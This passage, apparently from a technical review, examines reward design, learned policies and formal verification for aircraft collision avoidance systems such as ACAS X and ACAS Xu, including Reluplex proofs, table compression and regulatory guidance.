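With a time penalty of 0.001 per step, saving 100 steps adds 0.1 to the score before discounting. If the penalty for an NMAC is 1, a shortcut that saves 100 steps raises the expected score as long as it adds less than 10 percentage points to the NMAC probability. Passengers would not accept that much added risk to save time. The time penalty looks harmless because it is so small, and *AAM-Gym* (2022), a test environment for air-taxi policies, uses the same penalty to discourage aircraft from waiting in the air.

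The exchange rate also depends on when the simulator charges the penalty and whether the flight continues:

| Rule | Cost of an NMAC | Extra NMAC risk worth accepting to save 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Charged once, and the flight continues | 1 | 10 points |
| The same, plus one loss of separation | 1.5 | 6.7 points |
| Charged once, and the flight ends 100 steps before arrival | 1.9 | 5.3 points |
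| Charged at each of three steps | 3 | 3.3 points |

In the third row, the aircraft loses 1 for the NMAC and 1 for the missed arrival, but avoids 0.1 in time penalties. The last row represents two aircraft that meet head-on at a relative speed of 100 m/s and spend three one-second steps within 150 m of each other. Bertram and colleagues' simulator removes the aircraft after an NMAC and returns them later, so no row matches it exactly.

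A penalty applied at every step adds up to a large total in slow encounters. If the −0.5 applied every second, an aircraft that overtook another at 10 m/s, 800 m to one side, would lose about 47 points. An aircraft in the head-on NMAC would lose about 11, including the penalty for time spent inside 926 m.

Discounting can matter more than any of these rules. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a shortcut brings the arrival forward from step 200 to step 100. The shortcut raises the score by about 0.26, mostly because the arrival reward comes sooner. An NMAC at step 50, penalized once, lowers the score by only 0.61. The policy can therefore favor the shortcut even if it adds up to 42 percentage points of NMAC risk.

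A reward with no time penalty can have the same fault. The one in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (2023) gives 100 for returning to the original path safely, −10 for staying safe but missing the path, and −100 for coming within 1,000 m of the other aircraft. If an attempt to return can end only in 100 or −100, it has a higher expected reward than a certain −10 whenever the chance of coming too close is below 55%.

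### Rewards that favour ending the flight

Suppose the simulator subtracts 0.5 points for every step an aircraft spends too close to another, subtracts 1 point for a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and ends the flight after an NMAC. An aircraft that expects ten more steps too close to another would lose 5 points and could then gain at most 1 by arriving, for a total of -4 at best. An immediate NMAC would lose only 1 point, so the policy that maximizes this reward would cause one.

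Yang and Wei use no negative rewards in *Scalable Multi-Agent Computational Guidance with Separation Assurance for Autonomous Urban Air Mobility*. An aircraft scores 1 at its goal, 0 during a loss of separation, and otherwise 1 − d/D, where d is its distance from the goal and D is the greatest possible distance. They argue that a penalty is unnecessary because keeping apart always scores better. But the difference is only 0.1 when d is nine tenths of D, so the incentive to keep apart is weak far from the goal. They used this reward for tree search. If a designer instead used it to train a policy over whole flights, and arrival ended the flight, an aircraft circling close to its goal could earn 0.9 at every step and would score higher by never arriving.

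Adding the same number to every step's reward doesn't change which policy scores best if all flights last equally long. If a flight can end early, adding a positive number favours staying in the air, and adding a negative one favours ending the flight.

Newer designs partly address this problem. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026) gives the goal reward only once, so an aircraft can't collect it repeatedly by waiting at the goal. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026) adds penalties that begin before an NMAC, first for a predicted loss of separation and then for closeness during an actual loss, so the program gets useful feedback from flights that end safely.

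Ending flights after an NMAC can also distort the results. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026), an NMAC carries a penalty of 1 and immediately removes both aircraft, which leaves less traffic for the remaining aircraft to avoid.

### Correcting the tables in dense traffic

Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept a table and trained a network to correct it. The table covers two aircraft at the same altitude. Its advisories are to turn left or right at 5 or 10 degrees per second, hold the current heading, or fly freely towards the destination. The reward penalises near mid-air collisions (NMACs, within 150 m), closeness, alerts and sharp turns. With several intruders, the system scores each action by its worst value across all of them, as ACAS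 X does.

Each value in the table assumes that there is only one intruder. The correction is meant to account for the others:

Q(s, a) ≈ (1 − w) × Q_table(s, a) + w × δ(s, a)

Here δ is the network's output and w sets its influence. The better of two versions gives the network the states of the four nearest intruders together, along with the direction and distance to the destination. The researchers trained the network by flying one learning aircraft among intruders that followed the table with some randomness.

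The network's reward averages the penalties over the intruders instead of adding them or taking the worst. With four intruders, an NMAC with one of them lowers the reward by only a quarter of the NMAC weight, while the alert and turning penalties still apply in full. A designer who used this formula with more intruders would need to raise the NMAC weight to keep the same balance between the penalties.

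The test airspace was a square 10 km across, with random starting points and destinations. The table gives NMACs per 1,000 flight hours:

| Take-offs per km² per hour | No avoidance | Table, worst value | Table, nearest intruder only | Table with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 30.2 | 5.4 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 57.6 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 5.1 |
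| 60 | 85.5 | 92.3 | 29.0 | 17.4 |

At the highest density, the worst-value rule did no better than having no avoidance system. It alerted so readily that aircraft flew 7.7 times the direct distance, and the longer routes led to more encounters. With the correction, they flew only 1.6 times the direct distance.

Rates per flight hour understate this failure. If speeds are constant, multiplying each rate by the route length gives the relative number of NMACs per flight. By that measure, at the highest density, the worst-value rule had about eight times as many NMACs as no avoidance, and the corrected system had about a third as many as no avoidance.

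The correction clearly beat the worst-value table at the lowest and highest densities. At the densities in between, NMAC rates differed by little more than one standard error at most, though at 40 take-offs the corrected routes were less than half as long. Unlike the table, the network had information about the destination and a reward for approaching it, so some of the improvement may come from a better objective and not from learning.

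### Tuning the reward of a learned system

Cone and colleagues compared their learned policy with ACAS Xu. An earlier version had performed worse than the tables, partly because nobody had optimised its penalties. They fixed the NMAC penalty at 1 and searched for better values of the other three:

| Event | Penalty before tuning | Penalty after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC | 1 | 1 |
| Each update with an alert | 0.01 | 0.0007 |
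| Reversing a manoeuvre | 0.05 | 0.0869 |
| Ending an alert | 0.05 | 0.013 |

The alert penalty applies at every update, whereas the 2011 ACAS X table applies a penalty of 0.01 once, for a first advisory. Before tuning, an alert that lasted 30 updates received a total penalty of 0.35, including the penalty for ending it. Ignoring discounting, the alert was worth issuing only if it cut the NMAC probability by at least 35 percentage points. After tuning, the threshold was about 3.4 points.

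The researchers used a surrogate model to choose which penalties to try, as the ACAS X engineers had. For each set of penalties, they trained three networks from different random starts, kept the best, and scored it on its rates of NMACs, alerts and reversals. Each rate adds (R² − 1)/2 times a weight to the score, where R is the network's rate divided by ACAS Xu's. Lower scores are better.

The weights were 0.05 for NMACs, 0.80 for alerts and 0.15 for reversals. Doubling the alert rate from ACAS Xu's level would add 1.2 to the score, while doubling the NMAC rate would add only 0.075. The researchers weighted alerts so heavily because many networks had reduced NMACs by alerting in almost every encounter, and they needed to rule those networks out.

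Training gave inconsistent results even when the penalties were the same. With one set of penalties, the three networks alerted in 19%, 92% and 32% of encounters. With another, one alerted in 42% and the other two in nearly all. This variation led the surrogate model to favor exploring those penalties further, so the researchers overrode some of its choices by hand. They tried 147 sets in total and chose one whose three networks alerted in 27%, 22% and 19% of encounters.

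| System | NMACs per 10,000 encounters | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, before tuning | 62 | 16.0% | 1.87% |
| Learned, after tuning | 24 | 21.6% | 0.47% |
| ACAS Xu | 9.8 | 19.5% | 0.29% |

Tuning cut near mid-air collisions (NMACs) by 61%, but the learned policy still had 2.4 times as many as ACAS Xu and alerted slightly more often. The comparison may overstate the policy's performance, because the researchers tested it on the same encounters they had used for tuning.

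Half of the 50,000 selected encounters would end in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) without avoidance. ACAS Xu's reported alert rate of 19.5% is too low for it to have prevented nearly all of those NMACs, so the reported rates are probably weighted to match ordinary traffic. In an ordinary sample of 50,000 encounters, 544 would end in an NMAC without avoidance. Using 544 as the baseline, the risk ratios are about 57% before tuning, 22% after tuning and 9% for ACAS Xu.

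If the count includes only direct reversals, some of the 75% reduction may come from policies that stop a manoeuvre and then start the opposite one. The researchers added the penalty for ending an alert because policies could otherwise avoid the reversal penalty this way. Before tuning, reversing directly and stopping first each carried an extra penalty of 0.05. Tuning raised the first to 0.0869 and lowered the second to 0.013.

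### One reward, five different policies

In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), five learning methods use the same reward. It assigns events the same values as the air-taxi simulator does, but uses distances suited to airliners. An NMAC is an approach within 0.2 km on the same flight level and ends the flight. A loss of separation is an approach within 10 km on the same level, and the flight continues. The formula also subtracts the square of the scaled distance to the goal at every step.

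The researchers' own method, Diffusion-AC, starts with random noise and refines it in ten stages into probabilities for 27 combinations of heading, speed and flight level. They designed it to keep several different escapes available, where many methods settle on one. After training, they tested each method on 1,000 flights among 48 intruders:

| Method | Arrived | Loss of separation | NMAC | Goal reward | Safety reward |
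|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-AC | 94.1% | 2.8% | 1.2% | −95.8 | −1.98 |
| Safe-DQN-X | 91.2% | 7.2% | 3.0% | −98.7 | −2.87 |
| Rainbow-DQN | 90.3% | 11.3% | 5.4% | −110.4 | −2.72 |
| PPO | 93.3% | 10.7% | 6.4% | −98.1 | −2.14 |
| TD3 | 4.3% | 27.1% | 8.0% | −696.7 | −3.57 |

Diffusion-AC was clearly the safest of the five, but this advantage barely affects its reward. The distance penalty makes up almost the whole score, at about a third of a point per step for the better methods. An NMAC therefore lowers the score by about as much as three steps of ordinary flight. Cutting the NMAC rate from PPO's 6.4% to 1.2% directly improves the score by only about 0.05 points out of nearly 100.

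Even the safety reward does not rank the methods by safety. Safe-DQN-X had about half as many NMACs as PPO but a worse safety reward, probably because the formula deducts points at every step for loss of separation, while an NMAC stops all further deductions. Diffusion-AC lost an average of 1.98 points although only 2.8% of its flights had any loss of separation. That is about 70 points per affected flight, far more than a single deduction of 0.5 could explain.

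By these figures, an aircraft that caused an NMAC soon after starting would probably outscore one that completed its flight. The better methods did not learn to do this, perhaps because random exploration rarely brings two aircraft within 0.2 km of each other in a square 400 km across. If so, they were safe partly because training failed to find the highest-scoring policy. PPO reached a slightly higher reward than Diffusion-AC during training but had five times as many NMACs in the test.

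A setting outside the reward also affected safety. Diffusion-AC has a "temperature" that controls how strongly it favours the highest-valued actions. Raising it from 0.1 to 1, the value the researchers chose, increased the share of flights that arrived from 90.9% to 94.1% and the share that had an NMAC from 0.88% to 1.20%.

The NMAC rates may also be too low. The stated time step is about 30 seconds, in which an aircraft at 800 km/h covers 6.7 km. The real step was probably shorter, since successful flights took about 300 steps. But even at 1 km per step, two aircraft meeting head-on get 2 km closer each step. If the program compares positions only at the end of each step, it would detect about one in five direct collisions. The intruders also flew straight and never reacted.

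### Terrain in the reward

In *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026) at Turkish Aerospace trained a policy to recover a jet trainer from a dive towards the ground. The policy controls the ailerons and elevator. Its inputs include distances to the terrain, calculated from a digital map along a 16 × 16 grid of simulated beams.

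| Event or condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hitting the terrain | −250 |
| Exceeding the negative g limit of −2 | −250 |
| Perfect performance | Up to +250 in total |
| Level flight | Positive, but only with no terrain collision predicted within 10 seconds |

Under the last rule, the policy earns no reward for flying level towards a hillside. The rule works like a ranking, with safety ahead of level flight, because the policy can earn the level-flight reward only after the danger has passed. In a plain sum, that reward would offset some of the penalty for risking a collision with the hill.

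A trade-off remains between the safety of the recovery and how well the aircraft flies afterwards. If a crash also forfeits the positive reward, a policy that crashes with probability p and otherwise flies perfectly scores 250 − 500p. Losing a tenth of the positive reward then lowers the score as much as a 5-percentage-point rise in the probability of a crash, whereas Auto GCAS sets no rate for trading one against the other.

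A single beam ahead of the aircraft did not work well because it could detect an obstacle but not a way around it. The 16 × 16 grid performed best. The evidence for the final system consists of graphs of recoveries and approval from company experts, with no failure rate. A useful failure rate would have to exclude starts from which recovery was impossible. Training started as little as 750 m from the terrain, in dives as steep as vertical, but an aircraft diving vertically at 200 m/s needs about 1,020 m to level out with 4 g available to bend its path, as in the earlier fighter example.

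*CMRL* (2026) trains drones to fly among obstacles, giving one of four rewards at each step. The flight ends with a fixed reward if the drone reaches its destination, collides or leaves the permitted region; the reward for a collision is −10. Any other step earns a reward based mainly on progress. The region has a minimum and maximum height, so its floor serves as a hard deck. Penalizing the policy and ending the simulated flight at the floor teaches it to stay above that height, but nothing prevents the trained policy from crossing the floor in real flight.

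### Replacing penalties with limits

Li, Liu and colleagues enforce altitude limits with a mask. Before the policy chooses, the mask removes every action that would take the aircraft outside the three permitted flight levels or beyond its performance limits, so the policy can't select a forbidden level however strong the incentive. They deliberately left separation out of the mask and used penalties for it instead, so that the policy could explore more freely.

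An altitude mask is simple because the program can check the next flight level immediately, but a traffic mask would have to predict whether an action that looks safe now will still let the aircraft avoid other traffic later.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers several ways to build limits into training, including constrained MDPs and Lagrangian methods. In the Lagrangian version, the program adjusts the NMAC penalty λ while it learns:

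λ ← max(0, λ + η(P − ε))

P is the NMAC rate in the latest batch of simulated flights, ε is the limit, and η controls how fast the penalty changes. If the limit is 1%, the latest rate is 3% and η is 1,000, the penalty rises by 20. If the rate falls below the limit, the penalty falls, and the policy can put more weight on arriving quickly. Sunberg and colleagues fixed λ before computing each policy, but here λ and the policy change together and can overshoot.

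Very low limits are hard to train for. With a limit of one NMAC in 10,000 flights and batches of 1,000 flights, about 90% of batches would contain no NMAC even if the policy were exactly at the limit. The penalty would fall by 0.1 after each batch without an NMAC and rise by at least 0.9 after any other batch. Larger batches would give a steadier signal but take longer to simulate.

A filter can instead check the policy's choices in flight. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) does this for drones whose satellite navigation may be unreliable. The drones follow fixed routes, can only change speed, and should stay at least 100 m apart. If each reported position could be wrong by up to 30 m, a filter would have to keep the reported positions at least 160 m apart to guarantee that the drones are really 100 m apart.

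Filters work best when the policy has already learned to avoid situations with no safe action, so Choi and colleagues combined a filter with training in their air-taxi policies. A designer who uses a filter throughout training has to penalise its interventions, or the policy may learn to rely on them. If the filter failed in flight, the policy would have little experience of avoiding aircraft by itself.

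### Can a learned policy match a table?

Katz and colleagues doubt that learned policies are ready to replace tables. In their 2025 review, they describe techniques such as deep reinforcement learning as "often brittle" and say that these techniques need careful tuning to be safe. The 2022 experiment supports this view, since its networks behaved very differently after identical training and even the best one had more than twice as many NMACs as ACAS Xu.

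The best evidence for the opposing view is the 2019 experiment, in which a learned correction reduced near mid-air collisions by 81% compared with the worst-value table at the highest density. Kochenderfer co-wrote both that study and the 2025 review. The two positions are compatible because the correction kept the table and improved the part that was only an approximation.

With one intruder and few variables, a table is already close to the best possible policy for its objective, so a learned policy can barely improve on it. Learning has more to offer when there are several intruders or when climbs and turns must be coordinated, because no exact table exists for those problems. Diffusion-AC shows that learning methods have improved, but Li, Liu and colleagues compared it only with other learned policies. A convincing test would run a learned policy and the current ACAS X tables through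 the same encounters with several intruders, using traffic and sensor errors that neither was tuned on.

Even a learned policy that performed best in such a test would be harder to maintain than a table. When Cone and colleagues retrained a network with the same penalties, its alert rate could change from 19% to 92%, whereas recalculating a table from the same model and penalties reproduces it. Test results therefore apply only to the network tested, and engineers would have to repeat the tests after every retraining, even if the reward stayed the same.

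## Proving things about tables and networks

A proof can cover every state that meets its assumptions, including those that engineers never simulated. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a program of the same name for checking neural networks, mentions that engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. A fault that affected one encounter in 10 million would have an 86% chance of appearing in none of them.

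However, a proof holds only under its assumptions. A proof that assumes the intruder flies straight gives no guarantee against one that turns, and no estimate of how often intruders turn. Engineers still need a risk ratio to measure how often a system fails in realistic traffic.

### From single decisions to whole encounters

Some proofs cover a single decision, for example by showing that the system always issues an alert when an intruder is directly ahead. Others cover a whole encounter, for example by showing that the aircraft never come within the NMAC distance. A proof about single decisions may not show that the whole encounter is safe, because a system can follow a sensible rule at every moment and still end up in a collision.

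*A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* connects the two by dividing states into four groups:

- **Safeable:** whatever the system does now, it can still avoid the intruder from the next step.
- **Critical:** it can still avoid the intruder from the next step, but only if it takes a suitable action now.
- **Unsafe:** no action now can guarantee avoidance.
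- **Fail:** a collision has happened or is certain.

If an encounter starts in a safeable or critical state, and the system takes a suitable action in every critical state, the encounter never becomes unsafe. Engineers can therefore prove that a whole encounter stays safe by checking one decision at a time. Identifying the critical states is the hard part, because it depends on how the aircraft and pilots might behave.

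### Where a climb advisory is provably safe

The ACAS X programme used formal proofs during development. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) studied a version of ACAS Xa called run 13. They modelled aircraft encounters as hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete decisions such as advisories.

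The model has one intruder, which flies in a straight line at constant speed and never reacts. The ownship's horizontal path is also straight, and ACAS X has perfect information about both aircraft. After a first advisory, the pilot responds within five seconds with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter g.

Consider an advisory to climb at a rate v\* or more, when the intruder is level and the pilot responds at once. If the ownship's vertical rate is v₀ and its acceleration is a, the least height it can have gained after t seconds is:

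n(t) = v₀t + at²/2, until it reaches the rate v\*

n(t) = v\*t − (v\* − v₀)²/2a, from then on

Let r be the horizontal distance to the intruder, u the closing speed, and h the intruder's height above the ownship at the start. The advisory is safe if, at every moment t, at least one of these conditions holds:

|r − ut| > 500 ft, or n(t) > h + 100 ft

In other words, whenever the aircraft are close horizontally, the ownship must already be more than 100 ft above the intruder.

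Suppose both aircraft are level at the same altitude and closing head-on at 800 ft/s, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft/min. The ownship needs about 5.6 seconds to gain 100 ft, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 4,950 ft away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before responding, that distance grows to about 8,900 ft. The full model also allows the pilot to accelerate downwards at up to a third of g during the delay. In that worst case, the ownship needs almost 30 seconds to get 100 ft above the intruder, and the safe distance is about 24,300 ft.

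The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof, which shows that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) can occur in the model if every advisory meets the safety condition when ACAS X issues it. This holds no matter how many advisories it issues in a row.

### Checking 648 billion table entries

The theorem concerns an ideal system that issues only safe advisories, so the researchers still had to compare that system with the real table. They derived a second version of the condition that doesn't involve time, and proved that the two versions are equivalent. A computer can then check a table entry with simple arithmetic. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) has since transferred the safety theorem to the second version.

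Jeannin and colleagues checked about 648.6 billion combinations of state variables. Assuming a three-second pilot delay, they found that 2.3% were counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the condition but another advisory would have met it. The other 97.7% include states where no advisory could meet the condition, so not all of them were safe. The 2.3% figure isn't a probability of failure, because rare encounters have the same weight in it as common ones.

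Some counterexamples revealed real faults. In one, the ownship was climbing at 3,000 ft/min towards an intruder 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. If both had continued, the ownship would have been about 1,000 ft above the intruder at the closest point. The table advised "do not climb", which levelled the ownship off in the intruder's path and led to an NMAC about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, and the developers began correcting them.

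Many other counterexamples were harmless because ACAS X would have corrected its first advisory later. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore relaxed the condition to accept any advisory that a later one could still make safe. This cut the number of counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million. With a five-second pilot delay, assuming the pilot could accelerate more freely raised the count from the bottom of that range to the top.

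The researchers call this comparison a thorough test of the tables rather than a verification, because it covers only the grid points. ACAS X interpolates the costs between those points, so it can choose an action that is best at neither neighbouring point. Suppose a climb has a cost of 0 at one point and 10 at the next, a descent has a cost of 10 and then 0, and issuing no advisory has a cost of 4 at both. Halfway between the points, a climb and a descent each have a cost of 5, so the system issues no advisory because that still has a cost of 4.

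The comparison also leaves out online costs, including those for ground proximity, so an advisory to descend can meet the safety condition even if a hillside is just below the aircraft.

Jeannin and colleagues suggested building the safe regions into ACAS X. If the system replaced any advisory that failed the condition, the regions would limit which advisories it could issue. Engineers could instead add a prohibitive penalty to the table or an online cost during flight, but they would have to choose its size.

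The most restrictive assumption is that the intruder flies straight. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) instead modelled the encounter as a game in which several actors make independent decisions, and proved safe regions for that model too.

### Calculating what the costs lead to

The safe regions don't depend on the costs that produced the table. In 2014, von Essen and Giannakopoulou examined those costs in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* using probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event from every state of an MDP without relying on random samples. They rebuilt the model behind the 2011 table, with a pilot whose response time varies randomly.

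From the worst starting state, the probability of an NMAC was about 7 in 10,000. If the pilot always responded at once, the worst case was about 2 in 100 million. Almost all the risk in this model therefore came from slow or missing responses.

The analysis also found undesirable behaviour that the penalties may encourage, such as split advisories, in which the system issues an advisory, withdraws it and soon issues another. Under the 2011 scoring, a direct reversal adds a penalty of 0.01. Stopping for a second and then issuing the opposite advisory also adds 0.01 for the new alert, but subtracts 0.0001 for the second without an alert, so the total penalty is slightly lower. Cone and colleagues later closed a similar loophole in their learned policies by adding a penalty for ending an alert.

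Another example was the system's silence just before an unavoidable collision. The researchers calculated that, from any starting state, the chance of reaching a state where the system stays silent despite a serious risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was at most 0.3%.

Their most surprising result came from recalculating the table on a finer grid with the same costs. They expected fewer NMACs, but the new policy had significantly more NMACs and fewer alerts. Its total score was still better, because the extra precision let it avoid alerts. The same costs may therefore give an acceptable balance between alerts and NMACs on one grid and a worse balance on another.

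Von Essen and Giannakopoulou set targets for NMACs, alerts and the other measures, then used a program to search for penalties that would meet all of them, rather than choosing the penalties by intuition. In their tests, the program always found a suitable policy or proved that none existed. The table compares how the 2011 policy and one that they retuned on a grid twice as fine performed in encounters designed to make a collision likely.

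| Method of evaluation | NMACs per 10,000, 2011 policy | NMACs per 10,000, retuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking, moderately fine grid | 4.85 | 4.19 |
| Model checking, very fine grid | 2.90 | 2.31 |
| Simulation without a grid | About 2.6 | About 2.1 |

The retuned policy was safer by every method and had a similar alert rate. But evaluating the 2011 policy on a finer grid was enough to lower its calculated risk by 40%. Model checking gives exact probabilities for the model, and these can be well above the probabilities for continuous flight.

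### Replacing the table with a network

The horizontal table for ACAS Xu is much larger than the vertical table for airliners. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the values changed smoothly reduced it to just over 2 GB, but older certified avionics needed a table smaller than about 120 MB.

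The researchers trained a neural network to calculate the scores instead of storing them in a table. The network takes the seven variables that describe the encounter and produces a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. It needs only 2.4 MB of storage.

A network can reproduce the scores closely and still choose the wrong advisory, because the two best scores are often nearly equal. Suppose the table scores a weak left turn at 10.0 and clear of conflict at 9.8, and the advisory with the higher score is chosen. One network outputs 9.8 and 10.0, and another outputs 10.2 and 9.6. Both networks are off by 0.2 on each score, so the usual squared-error loss is the same for both, but the first wrongly chooses clear of conflict.

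Julian and colleagues instead used an asymmetric loss, which adds a penalty when the network underestimates the best advisory's score or overestimates any other score. In the example, this penalty applies to both of the first network's errors and neither of the second's. For states where the table calls for a turn, the asymmetric loss raised the share of network advisories that match the table's from 72–74% to 90–94%.

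Despite these mismatches, the network outperformed the table on most measures in simulation. The researchers attribute this to the network's smooth output, which removes errors caused by the table's coarse grid. A later version divides the work among 45 smaller networks to speed up the calculation, and still needs less than 3 MB.

Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, tested five of those 45 networks and found much poorer agreement. The networks matched the table in 92–99% of states where it advises "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it calls for a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from using different tables. Julian and colleagues compressed a table with 120 million states in total, while Boniol and colleagues used five tables with nearly 90 million each.

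### Checking every input to a network

The 45 networks accept continuous inputs, so testing cannot cover every possible input. Reluplex searches a chosen region of inputs for any that violate a stated property. If it proves that none exist, the property holds throughout that region.

Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive (on) and zero otherwise (off). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to try.

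Reluplex first solves the equations while letting some units break the ReLU rule, then repairs those units one at a time. It tries a unit's on and off cases separately only after repairing the unit five times without success. It also calculates the range of each unit's input. If a range is entirely positive, for example, the unit must be on, so Reluplex can skip the off case. After splitting about a tenth of the units into on and off cases, it could often use the ranges to determine whether each remaining unit was on or off.

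One property was that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved two versions of this property, each for different conditions, on all 42 networks it tested. Another property was that the network advises either "clear of conflict" or another weak left turn when the intruder has a large vertical separation and the previous advisory was a weak left. Reluplex found an input that violated this property.

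The study tested ten properties. Seven held wherever the search finished, two failed, and the search on the last one ran out of time. One of the failures affected 35 networks, in which "clear of conflict" could be the worst-rated advisory for a distant, slow intruder. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable and the property wrong, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

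Checking a single property on 41 networks took more than four days of computing time. The program used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a result. The researchers monitored the size of these errors.

Newer tools cover more kinds of network and larger problems. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image processing. Speed remains a problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 comparison by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, which found that no tool for air-to-air collision avoidance could both settle every case and handle large problems.

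### How a verified network can still fail

The Reluplex properties concern one output at a time. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's position and heading and determines which of the 45 networks gives the next advisory. A complete system whose outputs affect its later inputs is called a closed loop.

Suppose an intruder is directly ahead and the networks alternate between advising a strong left turn and a strong right turn every second. They never advise "clear of conflict", so they satisfy the property. But each turn cancels the one before, so the ownship's heading stays within 3° of its original course. At 200 ft/s, the ownship moves about 160 ft sideways in 30 seconds, far less than the 500 ft it needs to avoid a head-on NMAC.

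This failure is invented, but Boniol and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Bak and Tran found the networks for an early ACAS Xu prototype unsafe. A closed-loop proof has to cover every possible sequence of states and advisories, including the pilot's responses. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have proved closed-loop avoidance for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems based on early versions of ACAS X. Those proofs don't automatically extend to the full system.

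### Storing the network's mistakes

Engineers can avoid some of these difficulties by requiring the compressed system to match the table exactly. A safety net does this with a network and a short list of exceptions. A program compares the network with the table at every grid point and adds the table's advisory to the list wherever they differ. In flight, the system checks the list first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

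Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for HCAS, which issues turns, and VCAS, which issues climbs and descents. On average, their networks matched the tables at 99.65% of grid points for HCAS and 97.77% for VCAS. The mismatches, or exceptions, work out to about 7,500 points for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. Exceptions take up nearly all of the VCAS system's 223 MiB, but the researchers estimate that more compact storage would shrink the system to about 20 MiB.

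The guarantee applies only at the grid points, and the system rounds every real encounter to the nearest one. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's bearing. If they are evenly spaced, rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5°, which misplaces an intruder 10,000 ft away by almost 800 ft. An earlier safety net, described by Damour and colleagues in 2021, checked continuous regions between grid values, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds and with no vertical separation left.

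HCAS is also much simpler than ACAS Xu. It assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 ft/s, and each of its 40 parts has 53,792 states. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a comparable part of the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states, so a safety net for the real system would be much larger.

### Compressing the table exactly

Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams instead of a network. A binary decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer, with identical branches merged. Suppose the answer is yes only if y is true and at least one of x and z is true. If the first question is whether y is true, a "no" means the answer is no, and only a "yes" requires questions about x and z.

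The order of the questions greatly affects the diagram's size. For one table, reordering them reduced it from about 902,000 nodes to 484,000. The grid is also numbered so that neighbouring values differ by only one binary digit, which helps the program merge similar regions.

The five tables take up 944 MB each, and the diagrams between 1.8 and 2.8 MB. The researchers confirmed that the program generated from the diagrams gives the same advisory as the tables in every stored state.

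| Compressed system | Size | Differences from its table at grid points |
|---|---|---|
| One network for ACAS Xu (Julian and colleagues) | 2.4 MB | 6–10% of states that call for a turn |
| HCAS safety net (Christensen and colleagues) | 4.76 MiB | None |
| VCAS safety net (Christensen and colleagues) | 222.83 MiB | None |
| Five ACAS Xu diagrams (Boniol and colleagues) | 11.9 MB in total | None |

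The diagrams store only the best advisory, not the scores. ACAS Xu needs the scores to combine advice about several intruders, so the diagrams work with only one intruder. It also needs them to average over several possible positions when its sensors are uncertain. Christensen and colleagues' safety nets have the same drawbacks, because they too reproduce only the best advisory.

Diagrams make properties much easier to check. The program searches for states covered by a property in which the table gives a forbidden advisory. If there are none, the property holds. Boniol and colleagues checked all ten Reluplex properties this way and found that four failed for at least one of the five tables.

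Some of these failures don't contradict the earlier results. Two of the properties originally concerned scores, which the diagrams don't contain, so the new check must have used different versions. The other two had been tested on only one network each, but Boniol and colleagues applied them to every table. The property about a weak left turn failed on a network but holds for the table, so that failure may come from the compression, although the difference between the tables could also explain it.

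If a property fails on the table itself, engineers have to decide whether to change the table or the property. Compressing the table doesn't help them decide, because an exact copy reproduces any fault in the original.

### Approval for learned functions

By August 2026, European and American regulators had issued initial guidance on learned functions in aircraft, but the main industry standard was unfinished. Christensen and colleagues describe the current European document, a concept paper that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published in 2024. It extends the usual development process with steps for training a model and verifying the training. Applicants must also show that the model meets its requirements and behaves reliably throughout its intended operating conditions.

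EASA was still consulting on a proposed new issue, which covers AI in general instead of only machine learning. The Federal Aviation Administration had published its own initial guidance. A joint European and American working group was preparing a standard called AS6983, with objectives for assuring that a system has learned correctly.

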